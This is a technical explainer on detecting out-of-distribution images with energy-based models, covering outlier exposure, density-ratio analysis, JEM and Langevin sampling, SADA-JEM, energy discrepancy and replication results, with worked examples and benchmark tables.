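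### A ratio of densities

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what a network would learn if it minimised such losses perfectly. They concluded that many of the methods estimate the same few quantities and combine them differently.

For the energy loss, the argument goes as follows. Take one image x that could turn up in either set, and let r be the probability that it came from the familiar set when both sets are equally likely. Writing p_in and p_out for the densities of the two sets,

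r = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

The expected energy penalty for the image is then r × (E − m_in)² + (1 − r) × (m_out − E)² for any energy between the margins. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best energy:

E(x) = r × m_in + (1 − r) × m_out

With margins of −23 and −5, an image equally common among familiar images and outliers should get an energy of −14. An image nine times as common among familiar images has r = 0.9 and should get −21.2, and one nine times as common among outliers should get −6.8. Here too, the cross-entropy term doesn't affect the energies.

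The ideal energy thus depends only on the ratio p_in(x) / p_out(x). It ranks images exactly as a two-way classifier would if it only had to tell the familiar images from the chosen outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues call such a classifier a binary discriminator. The energy no longer tracks the density of the familiar data, as it does in the Gibbs formula. For example, an image that is extremely rare among familiar images but 100 times rarer among the outliers has r = 0.99 and gets an energy of about −22.8, close to the minimum.

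Density is a special case of the same ratio. If the outliers are uniform noise, p_out is the same for every image, so the ratio ranks images by p_in alone. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. It separated the two perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other outlier sets was 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing.

Outlier exposure combines the ratio with the classifier's confidence. If c is the top class probability that an ideal classifier would give the image and K is the number of classes, the ideal score is

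r × (c − 1/K) + 1/K

An image gets a high score only if it looks familiar and clearly belongs to one class. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin differs by country and the other is the same everywhere. Suppose the training outliers are poker chips. The best prediction for the common side is an equal probability for every country, but outlier exposure teaches the network to predict the same for a poker chip, so the network can't tell the two apart. An ideal energy model can distinguish them because the common side appears only among the familiar images.

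The confidence term can help when the test outliers are unlike the training outliers, since it doesn't depend on which outliers the researchers chose. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this by using house numbers from SVHN as the only training outliers for CIFAR-10. The discriminator rejected every house number in the SVHN test set but accepted an average of 72.95% of the outliers in seven other sets, including all of the uniform noise. Combining its output with the classifier's confidence reduced the average to 46.27%. They did not train an energy model this way, but according to their analysis, its ideal ranking is the same as the discriminator's.

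### The effect of changing the outliers

If the detector learns a ratio, changing the outliers changes what it learns. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with Tiny Images, the large collection that Liu and colleagues used, and OpenImages, a set of nearly nine million photographs. They evaluated the original researchers' published models for Tiny Images and trained their own for OpenImages. In the table, "other CIFAR" means CIFAR-100 when the familiar data is CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 when it is CIFAR-100. Each pair gives outlier exposure first and energy second.

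| Familiar data | Training outliers | Average FPR95 | FPR95 on the other CIFAR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 8.27 / 9.01 | 26.12 / 30.03 | 95.74 / 95.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 15.20 / 18.59 | 54.05 / 65.60 | 95.06 / 94.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 34.89 / 32.95 | 79.77 / 84.27 | 76.73 / 75.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 35.03 / 35.91 | 84.64 / 92.76 | 77.19 / 73.47 |

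Energy has a lower average FPR95 in only one row, so it doesn't keep the lead it had in the earlier comparison. The OpenImages rows may be somewhat unfair to it, because the energy model got only ten passes of fine-tuning while outlier exposure trained for 100. In those rows, fine-tuning also lowered the energy model's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.16% to 73.47%.

The choice of outliers mattered more than the choice of loss in the hardest CIFAR-10 test. When the test outliers were CIFAR-100 images, the energy model accepted 30.03% of them after training on Tiny Images and 65.60% after training on OpenImages. An ordinary classifier using softmax confidence accepted 60.43%, which is better than the energy model trained on OpenImages. The CIFAR images were selected from Tiny Images, so a network trained on the rest of that collection sees many very similar outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues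 think this explains the better results. The creators of Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images, so developers can no longer count on that advantage.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend using a large and varied collection of natural images as the example outliers. They also warn against trivial differences between the outliers and the in-distribution images. For instance, if one set has been resized with a different method, the network can learn to detect the resizing. It then separates the training sets perfectly but fails on new outliers.

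Across five combinations of familiar data and outliers, the average FPR95 was 60.83 for ordinary classifiers, 19.53 for outlier exposure, 18.89 for a discriminator that shared its features with the classifier, and 19.29 for a classifier with an extra "background" class for outliers. The energy loss was not included in this comparison. Training with outliers made a much larger difference than the exact form of the loss.

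### Getting outliers and weighting them

When a developer has no suitable collection of outliers, *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) generates them. The method, short for virtual outlier synthesis, works with the features that the network passes to its last layer rather than with images. During training it tracks the average of each class's features and how they vary around it, and treats each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. It then draws 10,000 points from each cloud and keeps the least likely one as a virtual outlier. These outliers lie at the edge of the familiar data, so training on them should help the network learn a tight boundary.

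VOS also replaces the two margins with a logistic loss. A small extra network φ converts the energy E into a score, and the loss is log(1 + exp(φ(E))) for a familiar image and log(1 + exp(−φ(E))) for an outlier. A familiar image has a loss of 0.13 if φ(E) = −2 and 2.13 if φ(E) = 2. Training φ sets the boundary between familiar images and outliers, so there are no margins to choose.

On CIFAR-10, VOS reduced the average FPR95 of a WideResNet from 33.01 to 24.87, with almost no change in accuracy. This is a useful gain without any outlier images, but Liu and colleagues reached a much lower 3.32 with Tiny Images. One likely reason for the difference is that virtual outliers enter at the last layer, so they can't directly train the earlier layers to detect anything new in an image.

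Du and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter, using networks that locate and label objects in photographs. With everyday objects as the familiar data, energy without special training had an AUROC of 83.69 and VOS had 88.70. Replacing the virtual outliers with Gaussian noise in the feature space gave 85.98, so roughly half of the gain didn't require outliers near the boundary. Outlier exposure with real photographs did slightly better than VOS, at 90.18. Compared with squared margins, the logistic loss lowered FPR95 by about 2 points on everyday objects and 10 on driving scenes.

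Choi and colleagues keep the real outliers but give them unequal weights. They noticed that a trained classifier doesn't spread its guesses about outliers evenly over the classes. In street scenes, for example, it assigns many of the outlier pixels to a few common classes such as road. Their balanced energy loss pushes harder on outliers that land in those popular classes. It first counts how often the classifier assigns outliers to each class. Each outlier then gets a number Z, the average of these class frequencies weighted by its own class probabilities, and its penalty becomes

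Z × max(0, m_out + αZ − E)²

where α is a constant. (The published formula has the sign inside the brackets reversed, which would reward low energies for outliers.) Suppose α is 10 and m_out is −5. If one class receives 40% of all outliers, an outlier that the classifier firmly assigns to it has Z = 0.4. At an energy of −9 it costs 0.4 × 8² = 25.6. An outlier at the same energy in a class that receives 2% costs only 0.02 × 4.2², or about 0.35.

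The weighting helps most when the data are unbalanced. On the unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell from 33.79 to 30.60 and accuracy rose from 74.53% to 76.22%. On Road Anomaly, a set of street scenes with unexpected objects, FPR95 fell from 53.01 to 46.60. On ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell by only 0.31 and 0.09 points. When Choi and colleagues reversed the weights as a check, to push harder on the rarer classes, FPR95 on another set of street scenes rose from 8.21 to 31.28.

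A third source of outliers is the inputs a system receives once it is in use. This "wild" data is free to collect, but it is an unlabelled mixture of familiar images and outliers. Treating all of it as outliers would teach the network to reject familiar images too. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (2022) introduced WOODS, which trains the network to reject as much of the wild data as possible while rejecting no more than a fixed share of known familiar images and keeping the classification loss below a limit.

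Suppose 1,000 wild images include 100 outliers, and the detector may reject at most 5% of familiar images. It can then reject only about 45 of the 900 familiar images, so the best way to reject more images is to find the 100 unlabelled outliers.

The main WOODS results come from a favourable setting, which *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024) copies and describes in detail. The wild data is 90% CIFAR images and 10% images from one outlier set, such as SVHN, and the test outliers come from that same set. This is the ideal case in terms of the density ratio. It is realistic for a system that keeps receiving the same kinds of outlier, but it doesn't show how well the detector works on new kinds. WOODS also assumes that the wild data contains no shifted images of known classes, an assumption that *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) drops.

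### A practical test on apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) compared several of these methods on a task closer to real use. The familiar data were 15,675 photographs of apple leaves, which a ResNet-18 learned to sort into healthy leaves and four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel its images. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers, none of which the methods saw in training. Accuracy here is averaged over the five classes, and AUROC runs from 0 to 1.

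| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | FPR95, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 1.000 |
| Energy, no fine-tuning | 0.934 | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 0.996 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.936 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 0.847 |
| Energy, fine-tuned | 0.923 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 0.212 |
| WOODS | 0.916 | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 | 0.847 |
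| Extra outlier class | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Without fine-tuning, the energy score was almost useless for detecting cars and flowers. Its AUROC of 0.404 on flowers means that a flower scored as more familiar than an apple leaf about 60% of the time. Compared with softmax confidence, the unmodified energy score gained 0.034 on cars and lost 0.011 on flowers, which doesn't support Shah's description of it as a meaningful improvement.

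Fine-tuning with the energy loss reduced the share of flowers accepted from 99.6% to 21.2% and lowered accuracy by about one point. The method beat outlier exposure on all three sets. Shah set m_in to the median energy of familiar validation images before fine-tuning and m_out to the median for the outliers, rather than reusing the margins from CIFAR. These margins suit networks with different energy scales. They are also less demanding, because half of the images in each group satisfy their margin at the start.

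Fine-tuning improved the features as well as the score. Shah measured the distance from each image's features to those of the five most similar training images. Before fine-tuning, this distance separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 0.81, so the network's features already contained information about unfamiliarity that its logits did not reflect. After fine-tuning, the distance's AUROC was 0.98, slightly better than the energy score's.

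This test was harder for WOODS than its original experiments because the wild data contained ImageNet-O images but no cars, textures or flowers. WOODS was also difficult to train. In early runs, the penalty for breaking its constraints grew without limit, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energies of familiar images rose from −8 towards 0. Shah had to cap the penalty, slow its growth and allow more false alarms. Outlier exposure and the energy loss also failed when the learning rate was too high.

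A network with a sixth output for "outlier" was the simplest detector and by far the best. Shah treats it as an upper bound because it requires labelled outliers, but outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images, also labelled as outliers. The network with the sixth output did have to be trained again from ImageNet weights, whereas the other methods adjusted a finished classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues' analysis implies that the extra output and the energy score would rank images identically if training were perfect, so the difference probably comes from the training procedure. The task may also suit a discriminator unusually well, since apple leaves photographed in an orchard look much alike and almost nothing else resembles them.

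## How is an energy function trained on familiar data alone?

Example outliers help most when they resemble the outliers a detector will later receive, and developers rarely know what those will be. A density model should not need example outliers. If training makes exp(−E(x)) / Z match the distribution of the familiar data, everything else should get a high energy, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the familiar data accounts for most of that total. The energy function must, however, be trained without computing the normalizing constant Z.

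### The likelihood gradient

Maximum likelihood training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the training data as probable as possible. For one image, log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. The first term is easy to differentiate. For the second, differentiate Z = ∫ exp(−E(x′)) dx′ and divide by Z:

∂ log Z / ∂θ = −∫ [exp(−E(x′)) / Z] × ∂E(x′)/∂θ dx′

The expression in square brackets is p(x′), so the integral is an average over images drawn from the model itself. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

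∂ log p(x) / ∂θ = (average of ∂E(x′)/∂θ over samples x′ from the model) − ∂E(x)/∂θ

Following this gradient lowers the energy of the real image and raises the energy of the model's samples. This is a form of contrastive training in which the model's own samples serve as the negative examples.

Suppose only three inputs exist, A, B and C, and all have an energy of 0, so the model gives each a probability of 1/3. Half of the training examples are A, half are B and none are C. If each energy is a separate parameter, the average gradient for an input is the model's probability for it minus its share of the data, which is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 for A and B, and 1/3 for C. Training therefore lowers the energies of A and B and raises the energy of C, and the changes shrink only as the model's probabilities approach the data's.

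This objective constrains the logits more than cross-entropy does. Adding a constant to an image's logits doesn't affect cross-entropy, but it changes the likelihood unless every image gets the same constant. The model's own samples can also supply outliers, so none have to be collected. If a CIFAR-10 model gives house numbers a low energy, they should appear among its samples, and training should then raise their energy.

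### Langevin sampling and its shortcuts

Drawing a sample doesn't require Z, but it does take many steps. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) starts from some image, often random noise, and repeatedly applies

x_(i+1) = x_i − (α/2) × ∂E(x_i)/∂x_i + random noise with variance α

The derivative here is with respect to the pixels, so each step changes the image in the direction that lowers its energy fastest. The noise stops the chain from settling at the nearest minimum. If the step size α shrinks on a suitable schedule, the distribution of the samples approaches the model's distribution as the number of steps goes to infinity.

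Samples from a short chain still depend on where the chain started. For example, if the input is a single number x with energy x²/2, exact samples average 0. With α = 0.2, each step shrinks x by 10% and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Chains that start at 4 still average about 2.4 after five steps and about 0.5 after 20. Using such samples in the likelihood gradient raises the energy in the wrong places. The problem is worse for images, because a chain can stay in one low-energy region and never reach the others. Training then cannot raise the energy of a region that no chain visits, even if that region is full of outliers.

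Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, starts each chain at a training example and runs it for only a few steps. The samples stay close to the data, so they mostly affect the energy there. Persistent contrastive divergence, which Tijmen Tieleman introduced in 2008, continues old chains after each weight update instead of starting new ones. Each update changes the weights only a little, so an old sample is usually a good starting point.

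Grathwohl and colleagues used the persistent version, with a replay buffer of 10,000 stored samples. For each new negative example, they took an image from the buffer, or fresh noise 5% of the time, ran 20 Langevin steps and put the result back. A chain therefore lasted 20 rounds on average, or 400 steps. When they started every chain from noise, they needed at least 80 steps per update, and training still eventually diverged. Each step takes about as much computation as a whole training update for an ordinary classifier, so the buffer reduced the computation for sampling by a factor of four but made training somewhat less stable.

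Their second shortcut was to add less noise than the theory requires. Their α was 2, for which the correct noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. That would have obscured the image, since pixels ran from −1 to 1. They used 0.01 instead, which makes each step close to plain gradient descent. If the theory for small steps still held, this would amount to sampling from a model whose energies were 20,000 times larger.

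These shortcuts had at least one strange effect on the samples. Images from young chains were almost always recognisable as frogs, and images from old chains as cars, though a chain's age should not affect what its image shows. Grathwohl and colleagues attribute the pattern to the persistent chains, since it could not arise if all chains had the same length.

### JEM: one network for labels and density

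The joint energy-based model (JEM) applies this training to a classifier's energy score. Its objective is the log-probability of an image together with its label, which splits into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first part is the usual cross-entropy objective and can be computed exactly. Only the second needs samples. One training update goes as follows:

1. Compute the cross-entropy loss on a batch of labelled images.
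2. Draw starting images from the buffer, replacing 5% of them with noise.
3. Run 20 Langevin steps on each.
4. Add to the loss the average energy of the real images minus the average energy of the samples.
5. Update the weights and return the samples to the buffer.

(The JEM paper's pseudocode has the two energies in step 4 the other way round. This must be a misprint, because it would raise the energy of real images.)

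Splitting the objective this way greatly improves accuracy. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained the same network to maximise log p(x | y) instead, its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 30.1%, compared with 92.9% for JEM. With log p(x | y), the biased samples affect the classifier's only training signal.

JEM's accuracy is about three points below the 95.8% of an ordinary WideResNet, mostly because Grathwohl and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the network. That change alone raised an ordinary classifier's error from 4.2% to 6.4%. Compared with an ordinary classifier that also lacks batch normalisation, JEM loses only 0.7 points. It loses 2 points on CIFAR-100 (72.2% against 74.2%) and nothing on house numbers.

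On CIFAR-100, JEM's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly, while the ordinary network was badly overconfident. In another experiment, Grathwohl and colleagues kept the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and used the rest as unlabelled data for the p(x) term. Adding the unlabelled images improved calibration but, to the researchers' surprise, not accuracy. They also found that JEM resists deliberately altered images better than an ordinary classifier, but they did not measure its accuracy under natural shifts.

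The detection results are more mixed. The table gives the AUROC of several scores for models trained on CIFAR-10. The outliers are house numbers, blends of CIFAR-10 images, CIFAR-100 images and celebrity faces (CelebA). Likelihood is the energy score with its sign flipped, apart from the constant log Z.

| Model and score | SVHN | Blends | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, softmax confidence | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
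| JEM, softmax confidence | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| JEM, likelihood | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, likelihood gradient | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Glow, likelihood | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

JEM's likelihood detects out-of-distribution inputs better than that of Glow, a generative model whose density can be computed exactly. But it does worse than JEM's own softmax confidence on all four sets, even though the extra training was meant to improve the likelihood. The energy of Liu and colleagues' ordinary classifier, which had no density training, had an AUROC of 0.91 on house numbers.

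### Divergence and the 2026 replication

The JEM models regularly diverged during training. Grathwohl and colleagues traced this to rare samples in the buffer with much higher energy than the rest. Such a sample produces a gradient orders of magnitude larger than usual, which can ruin the network in a single update. They tried limiting the size of the gradients, limiting the energies and skipping unusual samples, but each either failed to stabilise training or made the model worse. They had to restart from a saved copy with a new random seed, lower the learning rate or double the number of Langevin steps.

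Training was still unstable seven years later. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, trained the original network four times on CIFAR-10, twice with the original sampler and twice with a modified one. He used 40 Langevin steps from the start, the setting the original researchers had used to rescue runs that failed late. All four runs were stable until they diverged between passes 115 and 132 of a planned 150 over the data. In the two runs with usable records of the collapse, the average energy of the samples jumped from about −0.3 to almost 40, while the energy of real images rose by only about 1. This is consistent with a bad sample in the buffer causing the collapse, though Knopov did not keep the detailed records needed to identify one. Each run took 27 to 31 hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU.

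Before diverging, the best model reached 92.88% accuracy, almost exactly the published figure. Detection was less reproducible. With the original sampler, the last stable checkpoints had AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.61 on house numbers, against the published 0.67. AUROC also drifted during training, falling below 0.5 at five of the seven tested checkpoints in one run and two in the other. At those checkpoints, the model usually scored house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy stayed at 89% or higher throughout, so choosing a checkpoint by accuracy could have produced a detector that was worse than guessing.

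Some of this instability comes from how close the energies are. At the first run's best checkpoint, the average energy was −0.26 for CIFAR-10 and −0.21 for house numbers. Under the Gibbs formula, this difference of 0.05 makes the typical CIFAR-10 image only about 5% more probable than the typical house number image. Small changes in the weights can easily reverse such a gap.

JEM also did worse than an ordinary classifier on Knopov's other outlier sets. Its AUROC was about 0.73 on Textures, 0.77 on LSUN-Resize and 0.79 on iSUN, compared with 0.85, 0.94 and 0.93 for Liu and colleagues' ordinary WideResNet. However, that network was a different version from JEM's and included batch normalisation.

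The modified sampler replaced half of the noisy steps with noise-free ones. This did not clearly improve the results. The average AUROC over five outlier sets was 0.708, compared with 0.702 for the original sampler, and the two runs with the modified sampler differed from each other by more than 0.006.

### SADA-JEM

Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, improved JEM with two changes and called the result SADA-JEM.

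The first is sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing training method. Before each update, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours weights where nearby values also give a low loss. Yang and colleagues had found that the energy of JEM's training images changed sharply when they perturbed the weights, and they suspected that this harmed generalisation.

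The second change in SADA-JEM is to train the density term on the original images and the classification term on augmented ones. Classifiers usually train on randomly cropped, padded and flipped copies of each image, because these edits don't affect the label. JEM used the same copies for the density term, so it learned the density of the altered images, and its samples had visible traces of cropping and padding.

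The next table compares the models on CIFAR-10. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. The last three columns give the AUROC of the energy score. JEM++ is an intermediate version by two of the same researchers. The detection results for the ordinary classifier come from Liu and colleagues.

| Model | Accuracy | FID | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
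|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 96.2 | – | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| JEM | 92.9 | 38.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM++ | 94.1 | 38.0 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| SADA-JEM, 5 steps | 95.5 | 9.4 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| SADA-JEM, 20 steps | 96.1 | 13.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

SADA-JEM with 20 steps nearly matched the ordinary classifier's accuracy and had the best detection results on all three sets. Training was stable even with five steps. With ten steps, SADA-JEM was also better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 2.04% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.2% for JEM and 5.5% for the ordinary classifier.

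However, the ordinary classifier in these comparisons was trained without sharpness-aware minimisation. Adding it raises the classifier's accuracy to 97.2%, about a point above SADA-JEM. On CIFAR-100 the gap is larger, 83.4% against 77.3%. Yang and colleagues do not report how well the classifier detects outliers when trained this way, so the detection gains can't be confidently credited to density training.

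Yang and colleagues think augmentation caused JEM's poor detection, because training on altered images spreads the learned density over a wider range and makes outliers harder to tell apart. They point out that two other energy-based models trained without augmentation also beat JEM, but one of these, VERA, had an AUROC of only 0.33 on faces. Their ablation made two changes to JEM++ one at a time, and measured accuracy and image quality but not detection. Removing augmentation improved FID from 37.1 to 12.9 and barely affected accuracy. Adding sharpness-aware minimisation then raised accuracy from 93.6% to 96.0%.

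Sampling still takes the most computation. Yang and colleagues say that larger images need more sampling steps, which still limits the method on datasets such as ImageNet. They set the Langevin noise to zero, so their sampler is gradient descent on the energy.

### Replacing the sampler with a generator

A generator network can produce negative examples in a single pass. This is the idea of the energy-based GAN, but it can be derived from the likelihood as well. For any generator distribution g, Jensen's inequality gives

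log Z ≥ −(average energy of the generator's samples) + H(g)

where H(g) is the generator's entropy, a measure of how varied its samples are. Adding the average energy of the data to both sides gives a lower bound on the negative log-likelihood. The bound is exact when the generator's distribution equals the model's, so the generator trains to raise the bound and the energy function trains to lower it.

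Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models*, explain why this game is unstable. Minimising a lower bound is safe only while the bound is close to the true value. If the generator has missed the region that contains the data, training can lower the energy of the data to, say, −1,000, and the bound falls by about as much because it doesn't reflect the enormous increase in Z. In a toy experiment, the energy of the training data drifted towards minus infinity. Geng and colleagues instead train the energy function on an upper bound, which adds a penalty when the slopes of the model's and the generator's log-densities differ. This stopped the divergence in the toy experiment.

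### Objectives that need no samples from the model

Noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, estimates a density by training a classifier to distinguish training data from noise with a known density q(x). With equal amounts of each, the ideal log-odds are log p(x) − log q(x), where p(x) is the density of the training data. If the classifier's log-odds are written as −E(x) − log q(x), the ideal energy E(x) is therefore −log p(x). The normalising constant is learned as one more parameter of the energy function.

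This method uses the same density ratio as training with example outliers, but q is known, so its effect can be removed from the ratio. However, q is hard to choose. Uniform noise is so easy to tell from photographs, as in Bitterwolf and colleagues' test, that the loss soon falls almost to zero, leaving little signal to train the energy function.

In *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026) add different amounts of noise to the data and train the model to identify the amount. Each noise level has its own energy function, and a softmax over the negative energies gives the probability of each level. Data at similar noise levels overlap, so the classes are not trivially separable. Classification alone does not determine the energies, because adding the same function of the input to all of them leaves the probabilities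 unchanged. OuYang and colleagues therefore combine classification with score matching.

Score matching trains the slope of the log-density instead of its value. Z is constant, so it has no slope and drops out. But the slope depends little on how probability is divided between separate regions. Suppose 90% of the data forms one tight cluster and 10% forms another of the same shape. The energies at their centres should differ by log 9, or about 2.2, yet the slopes inside each cluster are almost the same as for an even split. A detector compares energies across regions, so an error in this difference could matter. The classification task supplies the missing information, and OuYang and colleagues prove that the true densities are the combined objective's only optimum. They tested the objective on generation and physics problems, not on outlier detection.

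#### Using other training images as negatives

Hao Liu and Pieter Abbeel (2020), in *Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Training via Contrastive Learning*, replaced Langevin samples with ordinary training images. Their method, HDGE, combines cross-entropy with a second loss:

−log [ exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_y(x_k)) ]

Cross-entropy compares the logits of one image across the classes, whereas this loss compares the logits of one class across a set of images x_k. For a photograph of a cat, the loss raises its cat logit and lowers the cat logits of the other images. The sum over the set replaces the partition function, which would sum over all possible images.

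Liu and Abbeel reported better accuracy, calibration and outlier detection than earlier energy-based training. But the method probably does not learn a density. If the images x_k come from the training distribution, the ideal logit is log [p(x | y) / p(x)] plus a constant for each class, which by Bayes' rule equals log [p(y | x) / p(y)] plus that constant. If the classes are equally common and their constants are equal, the exponentials of an image's logits add up to the same total for every familiar image. The ideal energy is then the same for all of them, as in the energy-based GAN. The training objective does not determine the energy of other images, so any ability to detect outliers would have to come from how the network learns, as in an ordinary classifier.

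InfoNCE is the best-known loss of this kind. It needs no labels and is common in self-supervised learning. For two altered copies of the same image, it minimises

−log [ exp(similarity of the two copies / τ) / Σ_k exp(similarity of the first copy to candidate k / τ) ]

where the candidates include copies of other images in the batch and τ is a temperature. The negative similarity acts as an energy, but it is the energy of a pair. It measures whether two images belong together and does not give a single image a score for familiarity.

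*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) describes a further limit of a close variant. Its loss is meant to stop the network from giving every image the same features, but as the features become alike, all the similarities approach 1 and the loss has no preferred direction in which to push them apart. In a small experiment, a network trained with this loss and a second, predictive task gave a classification accuracy of 51.6%. Adding an explicit penalty against features being alike raised this to 55.0%.

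#### Energy discrepancy

Energy discrepancy, which Tobias Schröder and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares each training example with slightly altered versions of itself. d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, give its definition. Let q(z | x) be the probability of turning x into z by adding noise. First define an energy for noisy inputs:

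E_q(z) = −log ∫ q(z | x) exp(−E(x)) dx

The energy discrepancy is then

ED = (average of E(x) over the data) − (average of E_q(z) over noisy versions of the data)

Under mild conditions, the training loss's only minimum, up to an additive constant, is the energy function whose Gibbs distribution matches the data. The normalizing constant Z cancels because adding a constant to E raises both average energies equally.

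In practice, each training example x is altered once to give z, and z is then altered M times to give candidates x_1 to x_M. The loss for that example is

log [ w + (1/M) × Σ_j exp(E(x) − E(x_j)) ]

where w is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable. Suppose w is 0.5, x has an energy of −2 and there are two candidates. If their energies are −1 and 0, the loss is about −0.29. If both are −2, it is 0.41, and if both are −4, it is 2.07. The loss therefore rewards the model for giving the real example a lower energy than its altered versions. All the candidates can be evaluated in parallel, with no chains, no buffer and no gradients with respect to the input.

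The candidates stay close to the data when the noise is small. In d'Hondt and colleagues' experiments, two rounds of noise moved a numerical feature by about 0.28 standard deviations. The loss never directly raises the energy of distant inputs, so whether those inputs get high energy depends on how the network extrapolates.

### Cost and quality on 29 tabular datasets

d'Hondt and colleagues compared Langevin training with energy discrepancy on tables of numbers and categories, such as census and credit records. They used five large datasets with 12,000 to 102,000 rows and 24 small ones with at most 2,000. Both kinds of JEM had the same small network and the same number of weight updates, as did an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy alone.

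Energy discrepancy usually took much less computation than Langevin training. On the large tables, training with four candidates took 4.4 trillion arithmetic operations, while training with 20 Langevin steps took 470 trillion, about 108 times as many. Much of the difference came from categorical features, which have no gradient, so the Langevin sampler had to evaluate the network once for every possible category at every step. On small tables with only numerical features, Langevin training took 3 times as many operations. Energy discrepancy with 32 candidates needed twice as many operations as Langevin training on those small tables, but the extra candidates hardly improved the model.

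The next table shows how well the models classified at the settings that gave the best overall results. It includes XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, for reference.

| Training | Large tables, accuracy | Large tables, ECE | Small tables, accuracy | Small tables, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.853 | 0.019 | 0.822 | 0.146 |
| JEM, Langevin sampling | 0.827 | 0.042 | 0.832 | 0.077 |
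| JEM, energy discrepancy | 0.854 | 0.015 | 0.829 | 0.121 |
| XGBoost | 0.854 | 0.010 | 0.840 | 0.056 |

On small tables, both kinds of density training improved calibration and slightly improved accuracy. D'Hondt and colleagues suggest that the density term acts as a regulariser, limiting overfitting. They note that they did little else to prevent overfitting, so early stopping or weight decay might have helped the ordinary classifier just as much. The ordinary classifier's learning rate was also twice that of the energy discrepancy model and ten times that of the Langevin model. With the same number of updates, a lower rate can itself reduce overfitting on small tables and leave a model undertrained on large ones. The Langevin results fit this pattern.

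The energy-based models were weak generators. The researchers trained XGBoost to tell generated rows from real ones and scored each generator from 0 (easy to tell apart) to 1 (indistinguishable). On the large tables, energy discrepancy scored 0.16 and Langevin training 0.10, while the best joint model of another type scored 0.79. On the small tables, the same two methods scored 0.59 and 0.48, while the best alternative scored 0.88. The 200 Langevin steps used to generate the rows may be partly to blame, but such low scores give little reason to think that the energies closely match the data's density. The study did not test outlier detection.

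### Is a better density model a better detector?

In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed that generative models can give outliers a higher density than the data they were trained on. In their best-known example, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives higher densities to images of house numbers. Glow's density can be computed exactly, so a poor estimate of Z can't be the cause. Grathwohl and colleagues tested the same case and reported an AUROC of 0.05 for Glow, which means that the house number had the higher density in 95% of pairs of one house number and one CIFAR-10 image. The AUROC was 0 for images of a single uniform colour, all of which had a higher density than the real photographs.

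JEM also seems to assign higher density to plain images. Grathwohl and colleagues sorted its generated images by density and found that, within each class, the highest-density images had a centred object on a white background, while the lowest-density ones had colourful backgrounds such as forests. The 100 highest-density images overall were all cars. This kind of density depends heavily on features that have little to do with whether an image belongs to a known class.

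High density also doesn't mean that an input is likely to occur. A standard Gaussian distribution with 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, is densest at its centre. But almost all samples lie about 55 units from the centre because there is far more volume at that distance, even though the log-density there is lower by about 1,536. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. A density threshold accepts the centre even though samples almost never land near it.

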